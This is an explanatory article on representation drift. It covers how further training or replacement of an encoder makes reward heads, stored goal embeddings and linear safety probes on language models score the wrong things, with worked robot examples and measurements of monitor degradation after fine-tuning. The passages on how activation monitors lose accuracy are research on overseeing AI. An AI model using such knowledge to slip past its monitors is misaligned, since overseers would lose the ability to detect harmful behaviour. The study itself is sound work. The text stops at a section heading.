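# Representation drift and the stability of objectives over learned features

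## Objectives that read learned features

Representation drift is a change, during further training, in the internal numbers a neural network computes for the same input. Many AI systems have objectives defined in terms of these numbers. For example, a formula may calculate a robot's score from them, or the robot may store one set of them as the goal it has to reach. If the network keeps learning, the formula or the stored goal can come to represent something else, even though nobody has edited it.

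A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training runs examples through the function, measures the error of the output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This process largely doesn't determine which internal number will represent which piece of information.

### A robot, a cup and two ways to state an objective

A robot arm has to lift a cup from a table, using images from a camera. Each image is a grid of pixels, and no single pixel gives the height of the cup. Comparing whole images pixel by pixel does not help much either, because similar arrangements of objects can produce very different images, as Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*. So the robot's network has an encoder, which turns the image into a vector, a list of numbers from which the useful information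 is easier to extract. The vector that an encoder produces for an input is called that input's features (papers also say "latent" or "embedding"). If x is the image and φ is the encoder, the features are φ(x).

Feature vectors in real models are long. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) describes an encoder trained on more than a million hours of video. The encoder turns a 256-by-256-pixel image into a 16-by-16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each, or about 360,000 numbers in total.

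A head is a small function that reads the features and outputs a single number. When that number is a reward, meaning a score that the robot learns to raise through its actions, a common form is

r(x) = w · φ(x) + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the products. The constant b shifts every score by the same amount. Chatbot developers also use this formula in reward models, which are networks that score written answers. *CRISP* (2026) puts such a head on the vector that a language model computes at the end of a text, and all eight public reward models in *HARVE* (2026) have a linear head, reading vectors of 1,024 to 6,144 numbers. A head fitted to detect one property, such as whether the gripper is touching the cup, is called a probe and can be used for measurement or as a reward.

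*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the linear form can represent any reward if the features are unrestricted. If one feature equals the desired reward, a weight of one on that feature and zero on all the others reproduces the reward exactly. So w can be trivial, with the encoder computing the entire reward.

The other way to state the objective starts from a picture. Someone takes an image of the cup in the air, runs it through the encoder and stores the result as a goal embedding, g = φ(x_goal). The reward is then

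r(x) = −‖φ(x) − g‖

which is the distance between the current features and the stored ones, with a minus sign in front. The best possible value is zero, and the robot gets it when the two vectors coincide. Nair and colleagues trained robots with this reward, using ordinary straight-line distance. Finding a goal picture takes little effort. In one lifting task in *Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning* (2026), it is the first frame of a demonstration in which the centre of a block is 6 cm above the table.

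A head can single out one feature, but a goal embedding includes everything the encoder records about the image, wanted or not. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) measured how much this matters on a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The parts of the image that showed the robot filled about half of it but supplied 72 to 79% of the squared distance between feature vectors, and planning on that distance solved none of six object tasks. A linear readout of the same features could locate the object well enough to succeed, so the features contained the object's position, but the distance gave it too little weight.

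To act on a goal embedding, the robot also has to predict the results of its actions. It can do this with a world model, a learned model that predicts how the features will change after an action. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) describes the usual method. The encoder turns the current image into features, the predictor predicts how those features will change over each candidate sequence of actions, and the planner ranks the sequences only by how close their final predicted features are to g, keeping the closest.

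Assran and colleagues ran a version of this on real robot arms in two laboratories. The arm executed only the first action of each plan, then planned again from a new image. Given a single goal image, it grasped a cup in 65% of trials, compared with 15% for Octo, a model that learns by imitating demonstrations. The encoder's weights stayed frozen while the world model learned. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) discusses this design alongside world models that predict future images pixel by pixel and world models that learn their own compact features along with the dynamics. In the last kind, the encoder can change while the objective is in use.

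### When the features swap places

Both w and g are lists of numbers, and they refer to a cup only when used with the encoder they were made for.

Suppose the robot's encoder has two outputs, the height of the cup and the redness of the scene, each between 0 and 1. The designers want the cup in the air, so they choose w = (1, 0) and b = 0, which makes the reward equal to the height. Further training then swaps the encoder's outputs, so that redness comes first and height second. The head is still (1, 0), so the reward now equals the redness.

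| Scene | Features, old encoder | Reward | Features, new encoder | Reward from the same head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup high, grey room | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 |
| Cup low, red room | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 |

The robot now gets more reward by leaving the cup alone and finding something red. A stored goal fails in the same way. The designers encoded a picture of the cup held high in a grey room as g = (0.9, 0.1), but under the new encoder the scene that exactly matches g is the low cup in the red room.

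The prediction error of a world model that trained along with the encoder does not reveal the change. Under the old encoder, the model learned that raising the gripper with the cup in it increases the first number. It has since learned that the same action increases the second. If P is the operation that swaps the two numbers, the new encoder is φ′(x) = Pφ(x). Swapping the entries of both the prediction and the true outcome leaves the distance between them unchanged, so the prediction error stays the same. The features have lost no information, but the old head w now reads the wrong one. The head w′ = Pw = (0, 1) restores the original objective, because (Pw) · (Pφ(x)) = w · φ(x).

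*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves the general version, that after any rotation or reflection of the feature space, every linear predictor on the old features has a counterpart on the new features with identical output. This freedom is a problem when training is meant to determine what each feature represents. In *DSReg* (2026), features that mix an object's position with the lighting predict the scene as well as features that keep the two apart. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, in many dimensions), no training objective that depends only on their distribution can distinguish the original features from a rotated copy, and a later use of the features can break "without any warning signal". Other distributions can remove the ambiguity about rotation, but a swap is harder to rule out. Research on recovering the true factors behind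 data generally accepts them in any order and at any scale. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) classes this as the strongest form of success and holds that every metric should score it as perfect, which would give the robot's new encoder a perfect score.

A clean swap of features is a simplification. When a new network is trained from a different random start, there is no reason to expect its features to be in the old order. Further training from existing weights, however, tends to move features gradually, and rotating them partway produces only a partial error.

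Neuroscientists use the same term, representational drift, for neural codes that change over days and weeks while behaviour stays stable. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) found that pattern in artificial networks that rehearsed old tasks while learning new ones. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* reports that, in mice that had already mastered a maze, decoders fitted to one day's brain recordings did progressively worse on more distant days, much as an old head does when the features it reads drift.

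### When encoders change in practice

The simplest case is a network that continues its original training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes matched to a language model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 more steps.

Models are often fine-tuned soon after they are finished, which means they are trained further to adapt them to a narrower task or a new style of answer. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, took four language models that each had at least two fine-tuned successors within months and tested whether probes for harmful requests still worked on the successors. The direction in feature space that separates unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the old probes worked about as well as before without adjustment. On the main test set, the chance that a probe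 scored a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one changed by −0.011 to +0.027. A linear probe's score changes only when features move along its weight vector w, so features can shift a good deal in other directions without affecting the score.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports less reassuring results. Fine-tuning usually preserved the distinction a probe was meant to detect, but moved its direction far enough to degrade the old probe. Fitting new probes on the updated model recovered most of the loss. The damage also depended on the subject of the fine-tuning, with privacy training hurting the probes for private information most. Drift evidently does not break every old head, and the size of the movement is a poor guide to which ones it breaks. Tsatsos's result also comes from fixed sets of prompts. A slightly wrong head would face a harder test in a robot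 that learns from a reward, because the robot searches for whatever scores highest.

An agent that learns while it acts will routinely change its encoder. Nair and colleagues first trained their encoder on images from random behaviour. As the robot improved, it reached situations absent from those images, where the features could be arbitrary, so they fine-tuned the encoder every few episodes on a mixture of old and new images. Their algorithm, as written, stores past goals as vectors but re-encodes past states whenever it reuses them. After fine-tuning, it can therefore compare states from the new encoder with goals from the old one. *JEDI* (2026) uses the errors of both the world model and the reward head to adjust the encoder throughout learning.

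Finally, an operator may replace the encoder. Google sells access to encoders that other companies use for search and classification, and its *Embeddings* documentation calls the feature spaces of its first and second Gemini embedding models "incompatible". Customers who upgrade must re-encode all their stored data. Both models output 3,072 numbers by default, so a program can compare a vector from the old model with one from the new model and return a number without an error message.

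### Changed preferences and changed interpretation

In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), Herd, Read and colleagues distinguish two ways learning can accidentally change what an agent pursues. Motivation drift is a change in the agent's preferences, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. In representation drift, the preferences stay the same, but the agent interprets the world differently and so applies its goals differently. Their example is a person who decides that "pets" should include cows, and who then protects and values cows as pets. The chapter also covers deliberate versions of both, in which an agent tampers with its own motivations or picture of the world to make its goals easier to satisfy.

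In the formulas above, motivation drift changes w or g, and representation drift changes φ. Either can make the cup robot's objective reward redness, the first by changing the head to (0, 1) under the old encoder, and the second by swapping the encoder's outputs while the head stays at (1, 0). Someone who saw only the rewards could not tell which had happened. Comparing the head with a saved copy would detect only the change to the head.

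The cow example differs from the swap in one respect. A swap scrambles the reading of features whose content is intact, and there is a correct new head to find. Widening "pets" changes what the concept covers, and the old preference may not settle whether cows belong. The chapter's other main case is of this sort: an agent built to maximise diamonds, defined as carbon atoms with four bonds, goes on to learn about quarks and has to work out what its goal refers to now. (Peter de Blanc had earlier treated such cases as a problem of translating a utility function from an old model of the world into a new one.)

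Herd and colleagues argue that preventing drift in an agent's preferences can make drift in its representations more harmful. People's preferences drift because anything that reliably predicts a reward tends to become rewarding in itself, which is how people come to value money for its own sake. Designers could prevent this in a machine by hard-wiring its goals and blocking this spread of value. But the spread also protects people's values when their beliefs change. A Christian who loses faith often still thinks it worthwhile to help the poor, because helping has acquired a value independent of the belief that first justified it. An agent with a few hard-wired goals lacks this protection, so a single shift in how it interprets them can redirect everything it does. Designers can choose human-like motivation, which is prone to preference drift and self-tampering, or fixed goals, which are vulnerable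 to "catastrophic" representation drift.

The argument rests on analogies with people, not experiments, and by the chapter's own account it allows no reliable conclusion. Its account of fixed goals matches the arithmetic of the cup robot, where freezing w did not keep the reward tied to height. The claim that many overlapping values would soften the effect of the change is harder to assess, because it depends on the agent's concepts not all shifting together, and further training of a shared encoder can move every feature at once.

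Herd returned to the subject in a later post, *the alignment stability problem*. In a note added in September 2024, Herd reported having found no other work that addressed it for systems with many complex goals. Herd also expected developers to build AI that follows instructions before they build AI with values of its own. People could then watch for changes in the AI's goals and correct them, but Herd thought this would leave competing humans in charge of several very powerful systems.

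## How reward heads and stored goals fail when features change

Other rearrangements of an encoder's features, including much messier ones than swapping height and redness, also leave the training loss (the error that training reduces) unchanged. A short piece of algebra explains why.

### Why training permits drift

Suppose the next layer of the network multiplies the features by a matrix W, so that its output is Wφ(x). Now multiply every feature vector by an invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect a second matrix, A⁻¹, undoes. If the next layer changes from W to WA⁻¹ at the same time, then

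(WA⁻¹)(Aφ(x)) = Wφ(x)

If training moves the features from φ towards Aφ while the next layer adjusts to compensate, the output stays the same for every input, and so does the loss. The gradient (the direction of change that training computes from the loss) therefore doesn't push the features back.

When the features change from φ(x) to Aφ(x), a reward head that is not trained along with them keeps computing w · Aφ(x). Preserving the old reward would require the head (A⁻¹)ᵀw, where ᵀ means exchanging a matrix's rows and columns. A stored goal g would have to become Ag. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, allow for one such change, rotation, by measuring the distance between two encoders only after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible.

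In practice, training limits which A are possible. Many developers use weight decay, which penalizes the squared size of the weights. Rescaling the features can change this penalty, but rotating them can't. Some networks apply a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, to each feature separately. The only changes that carry through this step exactly are reordering the features and multiplying them by positive factors. When a world model's loss is its error in predicting the features themselves, shrinking the features lowers the loss, while rotating them doesn't change it. The swap is still possible under all of these restrictions because it only reorders the features.

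### A rotation of 30 degrees

A partial rotation does subtler damage than a swap. Let the cup robot's features turn by 30 degrees, so that the encoder now outputs

first feature = 0.87 × height + 0.5 × redness
second feature = −0.5 × height + 0.87 × redness

where 0.87 and 0.5 are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees. The old head (1, 0) still reads the first feature, so the reward is now 0.87 of the height plus 0.5 of the redness. If the features had turned the other way, the sign would be minus and the robot would lose reward for redness.

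At 30 degrees, the two scenes from the earlier table stay in the same order, with the high cup in the grey room scoring 0.83 and the low cup in the red room 0.54. Other pairs are reversed. For example, a cup at height 0.6 in a room with no red scores 0.52, while a cup at height 0.4 in a room with redness 0.8 scores 0.75. The lower cup scores higher whenever its lead in redness is more than 1.73 times its deficit in height. If height and redness independently followed identical bell curves, one in six random pairs of scenes would be in the wrong order, because 30 degrees is a sixth of 180. The reward equals redness at 90 degrees and negative height at 180 degrees, where every pair is reversed.

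A robot that maximises the 30-degree reward would lower the cup by half its range if that turned a fully grey scene fully red, since it would lose 0.43 from height and gain 0.5 from redness. But if every room the robot could reach were equally red, the redness term would be constant and the head would still rank scenes by height. So the harm depends on the angle, which features the new reward mixes in, and how much those features vary.

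Tsatsos's measurements on language models fit this. If safe and unsafe prompts formed two round clouds of equal size, and their separation simply rotated by an angle θ, an old probe would keep a fraction cos θ of that separation. In models distilled by fine-tuning on text from a stronger model, the angles were about 30 to 35 degrees, which predicts that 82 to 86% would remain. The old probes kept 88 to 98%, probably because part of the rotation went into directions the probes do not measure. The rotation was not specific to safety. Distillation caused comparable rotations in 38 other directions that Tsatsos built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How".

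### Offsets, rescalings, mergers and splits

If an offset adds the same vector d to the features of every input, the old head's rewards all shift by w · d and keep their order. Multiplying all the features by one positive number also preserves the order.

A change in features can alter behavior even when the order of the scores stays the same. A filter that blocks every prompt above a fixed score will block more or fewer prompts if an offset shifts all the scores. Tsatsos found a similar effect in distilled models. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous on the original models and 38 to 68% on the distilled ones, although the ranking of prompts had barely changed. An offset can also affect a robot that can end its task early, because a bonus at every step rewards it for continuing. And if the designers subtract an energy penalty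 from the head's output, doubling the features halves the penalty's relative weight.

Scaling features by different factors does more harm than scaling them all by the same factor. If the objective were height minus half the redness, doubling only the redness feature would turn it into height minus redness.

A merger occurs when the encoder stops distinguishing two things. Suppose it now outputs height plus redness as its first feature and zero as its second. The old head rewards the sum, and no new head can recover height alone, because a high cup in a grey room and a low cup in a red room can have identical features. The matrix for this change has no inverse, so the earlier algebra does not apply. A merger usually raises the training loss, unless the current training task no longer needs the distinction.

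A split is the opposite change, in which one feature becomes two. The encoder might start to record the height of a cup in the gripper and the height of a cup on a shelf separately, using a previously idle output for the shelf. The old head has a weight of zero on that output, so it gives no reward for a cup on a shelf. A head that adds the two heights restores the old objective exactly, but, as with Herd and colleagues' cows, the designers may not have meant to include shelves.

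| Change in the features | Old head's ranking of scenes | Stale goal | Goal picture encoded again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same offset for all inputs | Unchanged | Matches a different scene | Old distances return |
| One positive factor for all features | Unchanged | Matches a different scene | Old ranking returns |
| A separate positive factor for each feature | Unchanged for a head that reads one feature; otherwise the trade-offs change | Matches a different scene | Right scene matches, but the distance weighs features differently |
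| Height changes sign | Reversed for a head that reads height | Matches a different scene | Old distances return |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | Some pairs reversed | Matches a different scene | Old distances return |
| Height and redness merge | Follows their sum | Wrong scenes can match | Wrong scenes can match |
| Height splits into held and resting | Ignores resting cups | Resting cups no longer match a held one | Resting cups no longer match a held one |
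| Change on some inputs only | Right for some scenes, wrong for others | Depends on the scene | Can still fail |

### Stale goals and fresh states

With a stale goal, the distance formula mixes two encoders:

r(x) = −‖φ_new(x) − φ_old(x_goal)‖

Suppose the goal picture shows a cup at full height in a room with no red, which the old encoder stored as (1, 0). After the 30-degree rotation, the same picture encodes to (0.87, −0.5). The distance between the stored and new vectors is 2 sin 15°, or 0.52, so a robot that reproduces the picture perfectly gets a reward of −0.52 instead of zero. The scene that earns zero has the cup at 87% of full height in a half-red room.

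Encoding the picture again solves this completely, because a rotation preserves all distances:

‖Aφ(x) − Aφ(x_goal)‖ = ‖φ(x) − φ(x_goal)‖

Two stale vectors from the same old encoder are safe to compare with each other. Problems come from mixing vectors from different encoder versions. This can affect any stored vector, including the subgoals that one part of a hierarchical agent sets for another, memory states saved with old experience, and the inputs of models built on an older embedding.

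Re-encoding requires a saved copy of the goal picture, and it cannot restore a distinction that the encoder no longer makes. After the merger, the goal picture and a cup lying on the table in a fully red room both encode to (1, 0), so the robot can get the maximum reward without touching the cup. After the split, the features for a held cup and a shelved cup, both at height 0.9, are 1.27 apart, where previously the distance was zero.

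### Misread features and lost features

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, make a similar distinction for networks that learn one task after another. They treat each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. If the direction turns but stays clear of the others, the layers that read it are merely misaligned, and refitting them restores performance. If it moves towards other directions or shrinks relative to them, the feature loses capacity, which later layers cannot restore. For a feature with direction uᵢ, the capacity is

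Cᵢ = (uᵢ · uᵢ)² / Σⱼ (uᵢ · uⱼ)²

where the sum covers every feature, including i itself. For two features of equal strength, this gives 1 when their directions are at right angles, 0.8 at 60 degrees and 0.5 when they coincide, which is a merger. With only two features and no noise, a refitted head could still separate them at 60 degrees. But networks often store more features than they have dimensions, and then a linear head cannot cancel all the overlaps.

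In a test on a real network, Masip and colleagues trained an image classifier on five tasks in sequence, tracked its main features, and rebuilt each task's head from the features' new directions. This would have restored the accuracy if misalignment had been the only problem. It restored accuracy on the first task but helped the others only slightly, and the remaining loss seemed to come mainly from features shrinking. Masip and colleagues call these results preliminary, and their method of identifying features is approximate.

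Probes on language models have fared better. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, old probes did much worse after fine-tuning in 43 to 54% of tests, but new probes recovered most of the loss. Quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory, caused a large drop in only about 1 to 3% of tests, so changing the weights alone does not necessarily break a probe. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a less complete recovery. As a model learned from rewards for coding, an old probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while probes refitted during training ended at 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. The other half might remain lost because the information is gone or because a linear probe can no longer read it. Probe directions can move more when a probe's own score is the training signal. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes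 Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), refitted probes turned by up to about 90 degrees.

Researchers also use "rotation" for a change that a new head may be unable to undo. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, Tang and Munos (2023) studied agents that estimate each state's value, the total reward expected from that state onwards. The agents' estimate is V = Φw, where Φ is a table with a row for each state and a column for each feature. Tang and Munos proved that if the agent refits the head perfectly before every small step of the encoder, the columns of Φ rotate, keeping their lengths and the angles between them. This rotation mixes entries from different rows, which can change the set of rewards available to a linear head. The cup robot's rotation leaves that set unchanged because it mixes height and redness only within each row.

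### Fine-tuning on familiar inputs

A rotation or merger of features applies the same rule to every input, but fine-tuning uses a limited set of inputs. Kumar and colleagues showed that it can change the features of those inputs more than those of other inputs.

Their argument uses a linear network. The encoder is a matrix B, the features of an input x are Bx, and the head v gives the output v · Bx. For training inputs xᵢ with correct outputs yᵢ, write the error as eᵢ = v · Bxᵢ − yᵢ and the loss as the sum of eᵢ². The gradients are

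for the encoder: 2 Σ eᵢ v xᵢᵀ
for the head: 2 Σ eᵢ Bxᵢ

Every term in the encoder's gradient contains a training input. A training step of size η therefore changes the features of any input u by

−2η Σ eᵢ (xᵢ · u) v

If u is orthogonal to every training input, every product xᵢ · u is zero, so the features of u never change. But the head does change, and it also applies to u.

A simplified version of the cup robot illustrates the result. Its encoder outputs only the cup's height, with equal accuracy in daylight and lamplight. Daylight and lamplight images use different parts of the input, so their input vectors are at right angles. The designers attach a new head with a starting weight of zero and train it together with the encoder on daylight images until the reward equals the height.

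Let b be the encoder's weight on daylight images, which starts at 1, and let v be the head's weight. When the steps are very small, b² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, and training stops when b × v = 1, which gives b = 1.27 and v = 0.79. In daylight the encoder's larger weight offsets the head's smaller one, so a fully raised cup gets a reward of 1.27 × 0.79 = 1. In lamplight the encoder still outputs 1, so the same cup gets only 0.79. If the head had started at 2, the lamplight reward would have been 1.82. If the encoder had been frozen, the head would have settled at 1, which gives the correct reward in both kinds of light.

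Re-encoding the goal picture also fails after this change. If the picture shows a fully raised cup in lamplight, the new encoder still maps it to 1. But in daylight the encoder outputs 1 when the cup is at 79% of its full height, so the robot stops there.

For linear networks with good pretrained features, Kumar and colleagues proved that the error on unfamiliar inputs stays above a positive bound throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early does not avoid the error. The bound depends on how far the starting head v₀ is from the correct head v*, measured by |(v₀ · v*)² − (v* · v*)²|, which is zero if the head starts out correct. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend fitting the head with the encoder frozen, then training both.

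They compared the three options with deep image classifiers, training on six datasets and testing on ten sets of images that differed from the training images. In one test, the networks learned "bear" from black bears and sloth bears and then had to recognise brown bears and polar bears. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test images | Train everything | Train head only | Head first, then everything |
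|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training, average | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Different kind, average | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Photos, clip art and paintings, after training on sketches | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Other varieties of the same animals | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Satellite images of Africa and Europe, after training on North America | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Near-copy of the training dataset | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

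On the near-copy, where little was unfamiliar, training the whole network beat training only the head. It also won on the animal images when the pretrained encoder was weaker (71% against 66%). Both exceptions are consistent with the theory, which assumes good features and a large difference between the two kinds of image.

The measured movement of the features fits the linear theory less well. The theory predicts no movement for inputs orthogonal to the training data. In the animal experiment, training the whole network moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. Some movement was expected, since real images of different bears have much in common, but a gap this small is weak evidence that a single head failed because only the familiar images' features had moved. *FACT* (2026), which repeats the gradient argument in work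 on choosing examples for fine-tuning, calls the linear analysis a simplification. Fitting the head first had a clearer effect, cutting the movement to 0.0011 for familiar images and 0.0009 for unfamiliar ones. That should also help any stored goals and separate probes that rely on the same encoder.

### Does fitting the head first prevent the damage?

Later work supports the basic finding. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) concludes that the state of the head when full training begins influences how far the features adapt. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues, 2025) tests the method in federated learning, where clients such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client then fine-tunes the model on its own data, which can make it perform worse on other clients' data.

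In Chen and colleagues' main comparison, fitting the head first gave the best accuracy on other clients' data for all six image datasets. On handwritten and printed digits from several sources, it scored 82.8%, against 67.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. The gain on chest X-rays was much smaller, from 76.3% to 77.5%. The features also changed less, and the advantage remained when they compared the two methods at the same training loss, so it was not simply a result of fitting the local data less closely.

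Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, found a case in which the method "only delays" the distortion. Their network has already learned most of the features it needs but must learn one more. The best head for the old features alone is wrong for the finished network, because it uses them to compensate for the missing one. Once full training starts, the head has to readjust, and the old features change with it.

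In a simulation with 20 old features and one new one, fitting the head first eventually distorted the old features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning. Boursier and Flammarion measured the distortion as the error of a head refitted to the old task, so a new head could not have repaired this damage. Training the encoder much more slowly than the head kept the old features nearly intact while the network learned the new one, and so did penalising the encoder's weights for moving away from their starting values. Both methods needed many more passes through the data.

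These results come from a small network and artificial data, and the alternatives have done worse elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues found that fitting the head first worked better than both kinds of remedy on their animal images. Tang and Munos tried faster learning for the heads of agents playing Atari video games, but it usually hurt performance because the heads reduced the error themselves and left the encoder with less to learn from. The animal image results may differ partly because the pretrained encoder already had most of the features it needed. A robot that encounters new objects as it learns is closer to Boursier and Flammarion's case, where a head that fits well at the start will have to change.

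## Measuring drift and testing whether the objective survived

After updating an encoder, its developers can measure how far the features moved and check whether the objective still scores inputs correctly. The two results often disagree. Features can move a long way without changing any score, and a small movement can make the objective rank two scenes in the wrong order.

### Movement that changes the score

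Write Δφ(x) for the movement of one input's features, φ_new(x) − φ_old(x). If the head keeps its weights w and its constant b, the score changes by

(w · φ_new(x) + b) − (w · φ_old(x) + b) = w · Δφ(x)

so movement at right angles to w has no effect. The cup robot's head is w = (1, 0). If a scene's features move by (0, 0.6), its reward stays the same. If they move by (−0.2, 0), a third as far, the reward falls by 0.2. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a movement in a random direction typically has only 1/64 of its length along any given w, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. Drift isn't random, though, and nothing in this arithmetic prevents training from moving features along w.

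Feature drift in any direction damages a stored goal. A robot that reproduces its goal picture exactly should get a reward of zero, but after drift it gets −‖Δφ(x)‖. The distance ‖Δφ(x)‖ is therefore a fair measure of this damage. For a head, the distance gives only an upper limit on the change in score, which is ‖w‖ × ‖Δφ(x)‖.

### What the usual measures miss

The simplest measure of drift compares the old and new features of the same input by distance or by cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Tsatsos found average cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 between language models and the successors distilled from them. For successors trained only by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), the figure was at least 0.9998, and old probes worked almost exactly as before. When the cosine is that close to 1, drift can do little damage,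 but at 0.8 the head may still work or may be useless.

A few features in language models also have far larger values than the rest, and they can dominate a cosine. Tsatsos therefore divided each feature by its standard deviation in the old model before comparing directions. Without this step, the cosine between the old and new safety directions in one model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts were used in the estimate.

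Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of features. Put the old features of many inputs in a matrix X, with one row per input, and the new features of the same inputs in a matrix Y. Subtract each column's average. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 when the inputs have the same arrangement relative to one another in both spaces. As *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes, rotating the features or rescaling them all equally leaves CKA unchanged. This is useful for comparing networks trained from different random starts, whose features have no common order. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recalls that CKA found matching layers in such networks where several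 earlier measures had failed. For a fixed head it is the wrong property, because a swap of height and redness gets a perfect score.

CKA can also be low when nothing important has changed. Unequal scaling and duplicated features lower it, according to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), and *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower it for otherwise identical features. The opposite error occurred in an experiment described in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), where CKA still indicated high similarity after researchers had removed enough components from a model's features to reduce accuracy by more than 15 percent.

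A narrower measure is the angle by which one concept's direction turns during training. The concept direction is the average feature vector of inputs with the concept minus the average for inputs without it. But a good probe for the concept doesn't have to point in that direction. Suppose unsafe prompts average one unit higher than safe ones on each of two features, and the second feature is so noisy that the probe uses only the first. If training then triples the difference on the second feature alone, the concept direction turns by 27 degrees while the probe's scores stay the same.

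*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a language model whose harmfulness direction turned by about 50 degrees during training. The original probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful example above a random safe one, fell only from 0.87 to 0.84.

Two further measures need an anchor set, which is a fixed collection of inputs with known correct scores. The developers re-encode these inputs after each update. Rank agreement is the share of anchor pairs that the old head puts in the correct order. The refitting gap is the difference between the old head's result and a new head's result when the new head is fitted on the current features. The table applies these measures to the cup robot, assuming that height and redness vary independently and follow the same bell curve centered on zero.

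| Change in the features | Average cosine, same inputs | CKA | Turn of the height direction | Pairs in order, old head | Pairs in order, refitted head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height and redness swap | 0 | 1 | 90° | 50% | 100% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 0.87 | 1 | 30° | 83% | 100% |
| Redness doubles | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0° | 100% | 100% |
| Height and redness merge into their sum | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0° | 75% | 75% |

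The CKA score is perfect for the swap, which reduces the old head to guessing, and lower for the doubling, which doesn't affect the head. The merger leaves the height direction unchanged. It also produces no refitting gap, because no linear head can now separate height from redness. A small gap is therefore reassuring only when the old head itself performs well. Rank agreement would have detected three of these changes and correctly passed the other. However, it depends entirely on which inputs are in the anchor set, and it ignores offsets that matter when the threshold is fixed.

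Similar feature spaces don't guarantee a working probe between unrelated models either, as *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) found.

### Old probes on new language models

Tsatsos's experiment shows that a rotation of up to 35 degrees can have little effect on a probe's performance. Tsatsos trained the probes on 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe questions use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and the same question about a person. He always tested them on types of question absent from their training. Their AUC was between 0.878 and 0.931 on the four original models, and it changed by less than 0.03 on the eight successors. On a separate set of prompts from other sources, the change was between −0.015 and +0.053.

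Part of the explanation is that AUC changes slowly when it is already high. If the scores of the two classes follow bell curves of equal spread, with their averages d′ spreads apart, then

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. A probe with an AUC of 0.93 has a d′ of 2.09. A rotation by 30 degrees would leave 87% of that separation, or 1.81, and the AUC would still be 0.90.

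The successors were also slightly easier to probe. A new probe fitted on each successor scored 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the original model's probe had scored on the original, which hid some of the performance lost to drift. On the successors, the old probe scored 0.006 to 0.033 lower than the new one in all eight cases, and this gap is a better estimate of the loss caused by the rotation.

Even so, the result is more reassuring for a filter than for a reward. AUC depends only on how often unsafe prompts score above safe ones, so the order within each class doesn't affect it. A robot's reward must order all the scenes the robot can reach, and the same 30-degree rotation reverses one in six of the cup robot's pairs. The test was also small. For one distilled model, the uncertainty interval extended to a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos considers even these intervals too narrow. All four original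 models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and all the distilled successors were made with a single recipe. On the separate prompts, the original probes' AUC was only 0.669 to 0.840, against 0.640 for a classifier that used just the wording, so an update had less performance to damage.

Other probes have degraded much more. Those in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* soon fell to near chance, and reversing the best-fitting rotation recovered only about half of the loss. Full recovery also required stretching the features along some 16 to 64 directions, so the rotation angle alone would have understated the change. The type of probe also matters. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) compared probes that forecast a language model's test performance while it trains. One type, fitted at step 200,000, still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the end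 of training, while another type's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later versions of the model.

### Which features move during reinforcement learning

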